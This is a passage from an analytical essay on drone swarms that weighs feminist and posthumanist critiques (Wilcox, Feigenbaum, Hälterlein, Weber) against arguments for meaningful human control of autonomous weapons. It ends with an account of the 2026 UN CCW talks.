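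The premise is easier to defend if it is narrowed to the claim that a writer who finds promise in the military swarm itself, and not only in stories about ants, has to explain how that promise is compatible with the swarm's purpose as a weapon.

The utopias also have problems unrelated to drones. The women of *Herland* practise eugenics. They ask those they consider unfit to give up motherhood for the good of the country, and Van is certain that the women are of "Aryan" stock. Their foremothers secured the country by killing its slaves. This closely fits Foucault's account of biopolitics, since the community fosters life by ranking lives. Tiptree's women go further and decide who may live at all, although Tiptree may well have meant the ending to disturb readers. Such decisions link the utopias to Wilcox's "biopolitical and necropolitical war" more firmly than the ants do, and the link does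 not depend on insects, since human governments have made such decisions too.

Getting rid of rulers wouldn't necessarily end exclusion either. The *Political Concepts* paper points out that histories of swarm robotics always mention ants and bees but leave out the economist Thomas Schelling, whose 1971 models of segregation were central to the kind of simulation that swarm designers use. Schelling placed two groups on a grid and let each member move if too few of its neighbours were like itself. Even when every member was content to live in a mixed area, the groups often ended up sharply divided, without any ruler to order it.

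### Masculine and feminine

Wilcox says that posthuman war could both appropriate and rewrite the "antagonisms of masculine and feminine". It would appropriate them by using qualities that people associate with women, such as cooperation and self-sacrifice for the group, to kill more efficiently while the same men stay in command. Rewriting them would mean changing what a fighter is, so that being masculine or feminine no longer determines who fights and who needs protection.

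Studies of drone crews offer some evidence that the old categories are becoming less stable. Daggett, a political scientist, argues that soldiers have made moral sense of killing by contrasting home with combat and distance with intimacy. Drone crews blur both contrasts because they may watch a person closely for hours from thousands of miles away, then go home after the shift. She calls the result "disorientation" and hopes it may lead to something new, but warns that it may also lead to more violence. In *Grim Reapers*, Clark (2018) uses interviews with former British crews of the Reaper, a large armed drone, to argue that the line between masculinity and femininity is unstable.

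These crews flew individual aircraft, and a swarm could weaken the effect. Someone who supervises 100 drones on a map may never spend hours watching one person, and may feel more like a traditional commander. Soldiers can also restore the old roles. Feigenbaum, in *From Cyborg Feminism to Drone Feminism*, cites research on American troops in Iraq who gave their ground robots names, battle commendations and war stories, and treated them as male. Doing that for each of 103 Perdix drones would be harder, which slightly supports Wilcox, but a unit could easily do it for the whole swarm.

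### The charge of exoneration

*The Feminist Exoneration of Drone Violence*, presented at a British International Studies Association conference in June 2024, makes a sharper objection. It accuses feminist scholars of "misplaced wishful futurology" about American and British drone programmes. According to its abstract, they have placed their hopes in the drone and its apparently transgressive pilot, and these fantasies of a different military future obscure the programmes' present violence. It proposes putting violence back at the centre and no longer treating the pilot as the main site of drone warfare's trauma.

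The abstract doesn't mention Wilcox's article, and it is about pilots and existing programmes, not swarms. Part of the charge wouldn't apply to her anyway, since she had already put the Uruzgan killings at the centre of *Embodying algorithmic war*. But her remark about rewriting gender concerns "the subject of war", which most naturally means whoever fights, and it is hard to see what the people under the drones would gain. A reviewer of Daggett's article asked whether dying by drone might also be queer, and the question is a good test for Wilcox too. If an air force loosened its ideas about masculinity but its swarms still treated every man of fighting age as a suspect, the old opposition would survive where it does the most harm.

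### Feigenbaum's drone feminism

Feigenbaum looks for hope in protesters rather than in the weapon. In September 1981 about 35 people, most of them women, marched from Cardiff to Greenham Common, an air base in southern England that was to hold American nuclear cruise missiles. They stayed because the Ministry of Defence refused them a televised debate. The camp soon became women-only. Haraway had these women in mind when she wrote about the cyborg.

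They had animal figures of their own. In October 1982 about 20 of them wove a web of wool and string across a site where contractors wanted to lay sewage pipes, and sat down in it. The police had to untangle themselves as they dragged the women out. The following February, over 100 women set out to enter the base inside snakes made of cloth and papier-mâché. Others cut pieces from the perimeter fence and made them into cooking grills. Feigenbaum thinks a paper snake became resistance only when the women used it to get past the fence and show how poor the security was.

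This is the best reply to the claim that nobody can separate the two uses of a collective figure. The web stood for weak strands that are strong together, and the camp ran without a hierarchy, so the women valued much of what people admire in swarms. They used these qualities to obstruct a weapon. What they did, and to whom, set them apart from the military, rather than the animal they chose.

For the present, Feigenbaum proposes a "drone feminism" that goes beyond a "posthumanist embrace" of the ties between body and machine. She declines to sort drones into good and bad, because doing so draws attention to the machine and away from the universities, laboratories, companies and chains of command behind it. She wants to spread responsibility across that network, but not so thinly that nobody is accountable. Her examples include protesters who cut the fence at RAF Waddington, a British drone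 base, and others who blocked an American drone base with giant copies of the UN Charter.

Model View Culture's *Drone Feminism* uses the same name for a different programme. It criticises governments that militarise technology in the name of saving women, and asks what women could do with their own drones. Feigenbaum's approach would lead one to ask who made those drones and who receives their data. Swarms pose a practical difficulty for her approach. Cruise missiles sat at a known base and travelled by road in convoys that people could block, but a ship far out at sea can launch a swarm of small aircraft from a tube, so protesters would have to find the factories, laboratories and budget meetings instead.

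## Autonomous drone swarms and human control

Opponents of these weapons have also turned to international law. Since 2014, governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and booby traps. Once switched on, an autonomous weapon can find and attack targets without further human involvement. Many campaigners want the law to require "meaningful human control" over decisions to use force, a requirement that is unusually hard to meet with swarms.

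### In the loop and on the loop

Diplomats describe human control by a person's place in the "loop" of finding and attacking targets. Someone in the loop makes the tactical decisions, such as whether to carry out each attack. Someone on the loop sets the mission and can abort it at any moment. If nobody is in or on the loop, people control the weapon only through what they specified beforehand, such as the types of target. According to Hälterlein, many governments, including that of the United States, rely on the person on the loop when they argue that autonomous weapons can be lawful. American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

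Armies with swarms would prefer to have people on the loop because an officer supervising many drones has little time to consider each target. Suppose one officer supervises 100 drones and each reports a possible target every hour. If the officer does nothing else, that leaves 36 seconds per target. With 250 drones, it leaves about 14 seconds.

An officer on the loop avoids this problem but relies on the swarm to carry out the mission as intended. The swarm's behavior results from interactions between the drones that nobody specifies in advance. Hälterlein lists three sources of surprise: the drones' effects on one another, unexpected effects of the operator's instructions, and surroundings that the designers didn't foresee. He also quotes the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon and said in 2016 that it would be difficult to know beforehand whether a group's adaptive responses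 would help or harm a mission.

Testing each drone doesn't solve this. If a drone has only two possible behaviours, ten drones have 1,024 combinations, and 100 drones have more than a million trillion trillion. Most of those combinations will be harmless, and engineers can test a sample. They can also impose hard limits. If no drone can cross a certain line on the map, the swarm can't either, however it behaves.

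A drone swarm may break the laws of war even if each drone obeys its own limit. Those laws (international humanitarian law) forbid attacks that are likely to harm civilians excessively in relation to the military advantage. Suppose designers let a drone strike only if it estimates that the strike will kill no more than one civilian. Ten drones that attack the same street at once, without taking account of one another, could kill ten civilians for an advantage that one strike would have achieved, which may be excessive. The designers could make the drones share a running total of expected deaths, but the drones would then need to stay in contact, and the army would lose some of the independence it wanted from them.

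The power to abort has a similar weakness. Helsing, a German arms company, says its HX-2 drone can find and engage targets without a signal or a continuous data connection. This protects the drone from jamming, but a drone that has lost contact can't receive an order to stop. Even when an order to abort succeeds, it only prevents further attacks and doesn't settle who is responsible for any the drone has already carried out.

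A lawyer might answer that a commander who knowingly launches an unpredictable weapon is responsible for whatever follows. That rule is reasonable, but under it the commander is responsible for the launch, not for a decision about any particular victim. The rule also amounts to a ban on swarms if nobody can make them predictable enough.

### Inherited risks and shared control

Hälterlein cites Wilcox's swarm article when he writes that armies appropriate the laws of non-human life to destroy people they have dehumanised. He himself argues that a robot swarm inherits the risks of natural swarms along with their useful properties. The interactions that let a swarm reorganise after losing members can also produce an attack that nobody wanted, so engineers can't remove the danger without losing some of the benefit.

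Drones that followed the scent rule of ants would inherit one of its flaws, since they too would ignore a shorter path that opened late. But most of the risk comes from having many parts that react to one another, whether or not anyone copied them from an animal. Hälterlein notes that complexity scientists study financial markets in the same terms, and markets crash even though they aren't modeled on insects. His warning about unpredictability would hold even if Vehlken is right that engineers learned more from simulations than from nature.

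According to Hälterlein, armies try to manage the risk by keeping swarms at the "edge of chaos", where they have enough freedom to adapt but still follow the mission. Too little control leaves harmful behaviour unchecked, while too much can make the swarm less adaptable or even cause the behaviour the commander wanted to prevent.

Hälterlein gives two examples from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In one project, drones assess their situation and recommend joint actions, which a supervisor approves or rejects. In another, small infantry units direct up to 250 robots with tactics from a playbook, and the system is supposed to help the commander understand what the swarm is doing. Researchers call this "teaming" instead of control because information flows both ways and each side affects what the other does next. Hälterlein concludes that control has become "more-than-human" and that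 the commander is now one node in a network.

This goes further than his examples support, because people and machines can influence each other without having equal authority. The supervisor in the first project can still say no, just as a ship's captain depends on the navigator's reports but remains in command.

Hälterlein is more convincing when he warns that the dangers multiply if lawyers look only at the person or only at the machine. An inquiry into a wrongful attack would have to establish what the swarm recommended, what the supervisor could see, and how much time the supervisor had to decide. Hälterlein wants to keep legal limits on swarms, but he leaves open what a law for this shared control would look like.

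### A law of war less centred on humans

Arvidsson and Sjöstedt (2023) point out in *Ordering Human–Other Relationships* that the laws of war have no rules for swarms as such. Legal scholars almost automatically treat a drone swarm as a weapon, which a state must review under Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions before using it in combat. Arvidsson and Sjöstedt suggest recognising the swarm instead as one of many kinds of "warfighter". Like a soldier, it would have to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. States would have to review all new warfighters, not just the mainly technological ones.

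They think soldiers and swarms have more in common than the law admits. Armies train recruits to put the commander's intentions before their own, so a soldier is already part of a larger body. The line between human and non-human fighters has also blurred in practice. In 2014 the Taliban released a video of a captured military dog and called it an American prisoner of war, a status the law reserves for humans. The dog was actually working for the British.

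They propose more broadly that the law should deal with "violent outbursts" of every kind, including volcanic eruptions and locust swarms, without giving humans any specific priority.

Treating the swarm as a warfighter would focus attention on what it does, but the law influences soldiers partly because they can understand an order, refuse it, and go to prison. The same 1977 treaty requires armed forces to have a responsible command and a system of discipline. An army can reprogram or scrap a drone but can't discipline it in that sense, and a commander on trial might try to shift some of the blame to a machine that no court can punish. Arvidsson and Sjöstedt insist on distributing responsibility among humans, but they don't say how to divide it.

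They also mention a Colombian tribunal that in 2019 recognised the environment as a "silent victim" of the country's armed conflict. This shows that a court can give legal standing to something that isn't human. But unlike a warfighter, a victim has no duties to carry out and needs only somebody to speak for it.

Removing the priority of humans is harder to reconcile with Wilcox's concerns. She writes about people whom others treat as less than human, and many of them would presumably like the full protection of human status before lawyers give it up. Arvidsson and Sjöstedt would answer that the law has never protected all humans equally. Citing Wilcox, they say that in practice people mostly equate civilians with women, and combatants with men of military age. That is a serious fault, but properly applying the existing distinction between civilians and combatants can correct it without giving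 people and locusts equal status.

### Rival pictures of the future

In *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence*, the media scholar Jutta Weber (2023) examines the futures that people imagine for these weapons. The military and industry portray drones as precise and clean, and as saving the lives of their own soldiers. They present full autonomy as either far off or safe because somebody will always be on the loop. Hollywood films show a conscious machine that wants to exterminate humanity. Weber thinks the films make it easier to dismiss the real danger. She quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, who complained that defence officials had dismissed it because their experts thought "the Skynet thing" unlikely, a reference to the computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

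Arms-control advocates responded with their own film in 2017, when Russell and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, released *Slaughterbots*. It had more than two million views within days. In the film, an executive presents small drones that recognise faces and boasts that 25 million dollars will buy enough of them to kill half a city, "the bad half". Swarms then murder members of parliament and politically active students. Weber prefers this picture because the drones have no consciousness or aims of their own. Like a target-seeking torpedo, they are autonomous in the sense that they pursue a goal people have chosen. She regards them as potential weapons of mass destruction because whoever can launch a few can launch thousands.

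The swarms in the film *Slaughterbots* work perfectly, and they are dangerous because they obey murderers. Hälterlein worries about swarms that depart from what their commanders intended. More reliable software would reduce that risk but make the weapon in the film more effective. Requiring a human to approve each target wouldn't stop a murderer either, but it would slow one down, since one person taking 36 seconds per target would need 100 hours to approve 10,000 killings.

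The film also depicts drones as being as precise as the arms industry claims, since they find exactly their intended targets. It leaves out the civilians whom a real swarm might mistake for fighters, who are most at risk if Wilcox is right about racialisation.

### Whether a person must decide

On the website that carries its *RevCon Press release Sat 21st*, the coalition Stop Killer Robots calls for new international law to ensure human control over force. It makes race and gender part of its case, warning that autonomous weapons could reinforce racial discrimination. It also campaigns against "digital dehumanisation", its term for technology that reduces the value of human beings. Such campaigners, including feminists, therefore share much of Wilcox's diagnosis. Wilcox returned to the subject in a chapter on killer robots, race and AI for the collection *Feminist AI* (2023).

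Posthumanists have doubts about requiring a human decision, because the requirement seems to assume an independent person who stands outside the machinery and judges freely. Hälterlein says that this ideal of autonomy takes the white, able-bodied adult man as its model, and that shared control doesn't fit it. The Uruzgan killings, which Wilcox had already analysed, are the best evidence for the posthumanists, because people were making the decisions there.

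Campaigners can reply that they need somebody who can refuse, and whom a court can question and punish afterwards. They don't need to believe that human judgement is perfect or independent. Courts hold drivers responsible for accidents without deciding whether anyone is truly self-contained. Human control failed in Uruzgan, but there were people to hold to account.

The posthumanists' best answer is that such a person may only be a scapegoat. If an officer has 14 seconds to approve a program's recommendation, blaming the officer protects the program's designers and the general who decided that one person could supervise 250 drones. This is right, but it is a reason to hold more people responsible, not to let the swarm decide. It is also a reason to define "meaningful" human control strictly, as having enough time, enough information and a real power to say no.

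The two positions are also compatible. Hälterlein draws his criticism of autonomy from an essay by Weber and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, yet Weber says that a ban is "desperately needed". Campaigners have the better case on whether to require human control, and the posthumanists' doubts are most useful for drafting a definition of it.

### Wilcox's forecast and the wars since 2017

In 2017, Wilcox predicted that warfighters would be understood as swarms. Three years later, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute still called swarm robotics "rather brittle" and not yet operational. Checking her forecast against later events requires distinguishing between how many drones an army uses, whether they can attack without a person, and whether they coordinate with one another, because only coordination makes them a swarm.

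The closest match to an autonomous swarm came in May 2021, when Israeli forces reportedly used a drone swarm called Legion-X against Hamas. Its manufacturer, Elbit Systems, says the swarm has "adaptive, complex, collective behaviours", though Hälterlein warns against taking such claims at face value. The drones reportedly searched for targets and relayed information, so people may still have made every decision to attack.

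The location matters for Wilcox's claim about race because Mbembe used the Israeli occupation as a case of necropolitics. But one operation can't establish a pattern of unequal exposure, and reports of this operation don't show whether the drones mistook civilians for fighters.

The American Replicator initiative began in 2023 as a plan to field thousands of uncrewed systems cheap enough to lose. It focused first on quantity, since each machine could operate alone. By November 2024 the Pentagon had also hired companies to write software to coordinate hundreds or thousands of them, so Replicator was at least partly an attempt to build swarms.

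In the war in Ukraine, both sides have flown huge numbers of small drones, mostly with a pilot for each rather than in swarms. Saker, a Ukrainian company, announced in 2023 that its autonomous drones were in use, but a drone can attack autonomously without being part of a swarm. In November 2024 Germany said it would send Ukraine 4,000 of Helsing's HX-2 drones. Helsing's claim that several HX-2s can form a swarm does not show that they have done so in battle.

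Much the same was true in November 2026. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, quoted activists as saying that armed drones able to strike independently had appeared in some conflicts, but not on a wide scale. The activists were talking about autonomy, so even those drones may not have operated in swarms.

Wilcox was right about the direction of military investment, since states have put money into large groups of cheap, linked machines. Her contrast between the swarm and the individual warfighter has held up less well, because a war in which each drone has its own pilot still involves many individual warfighters.

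### The UN talks at the end of 2026

In 2023 the member states of the CCW asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. The group had to work by consensus, without deciding in advance whether the result would be binding. Its chair, the Netherlands, produced a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states supported negotiating on the basis of the group's work, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

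The experts finished in September 2026 with a weaker text. Morales (2026), in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas*, reported that the text defined autonomous weapons but diluted the provisions on controlling them. The South Korean magazine 한겨레21, in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), found that phrases about human control and protection had disappeared from the draft. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), acknowledged that the report didn't fully reflect the group's progress, but considered it enough to start negotiating a treaty and called on states to do so at a review conference in November.

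Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed such negotiations. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the conference weakened the proposal on its last night. His newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, so he isn't neutral, but he gives the successive wordings. Under the text at about two in the morning on 21 November, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

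The countries agreed to develop an instrument by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that it could also be seen as falling short. Since the convention works by consensus, any one of its 128 members can block the next step. Until that changes, each government can decide for itself how much human judgement a swarm needs.

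Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue one outside the convention. Campaigners against landmines won their ban that way in 1997, and neither the United States nor Russia has joined it.
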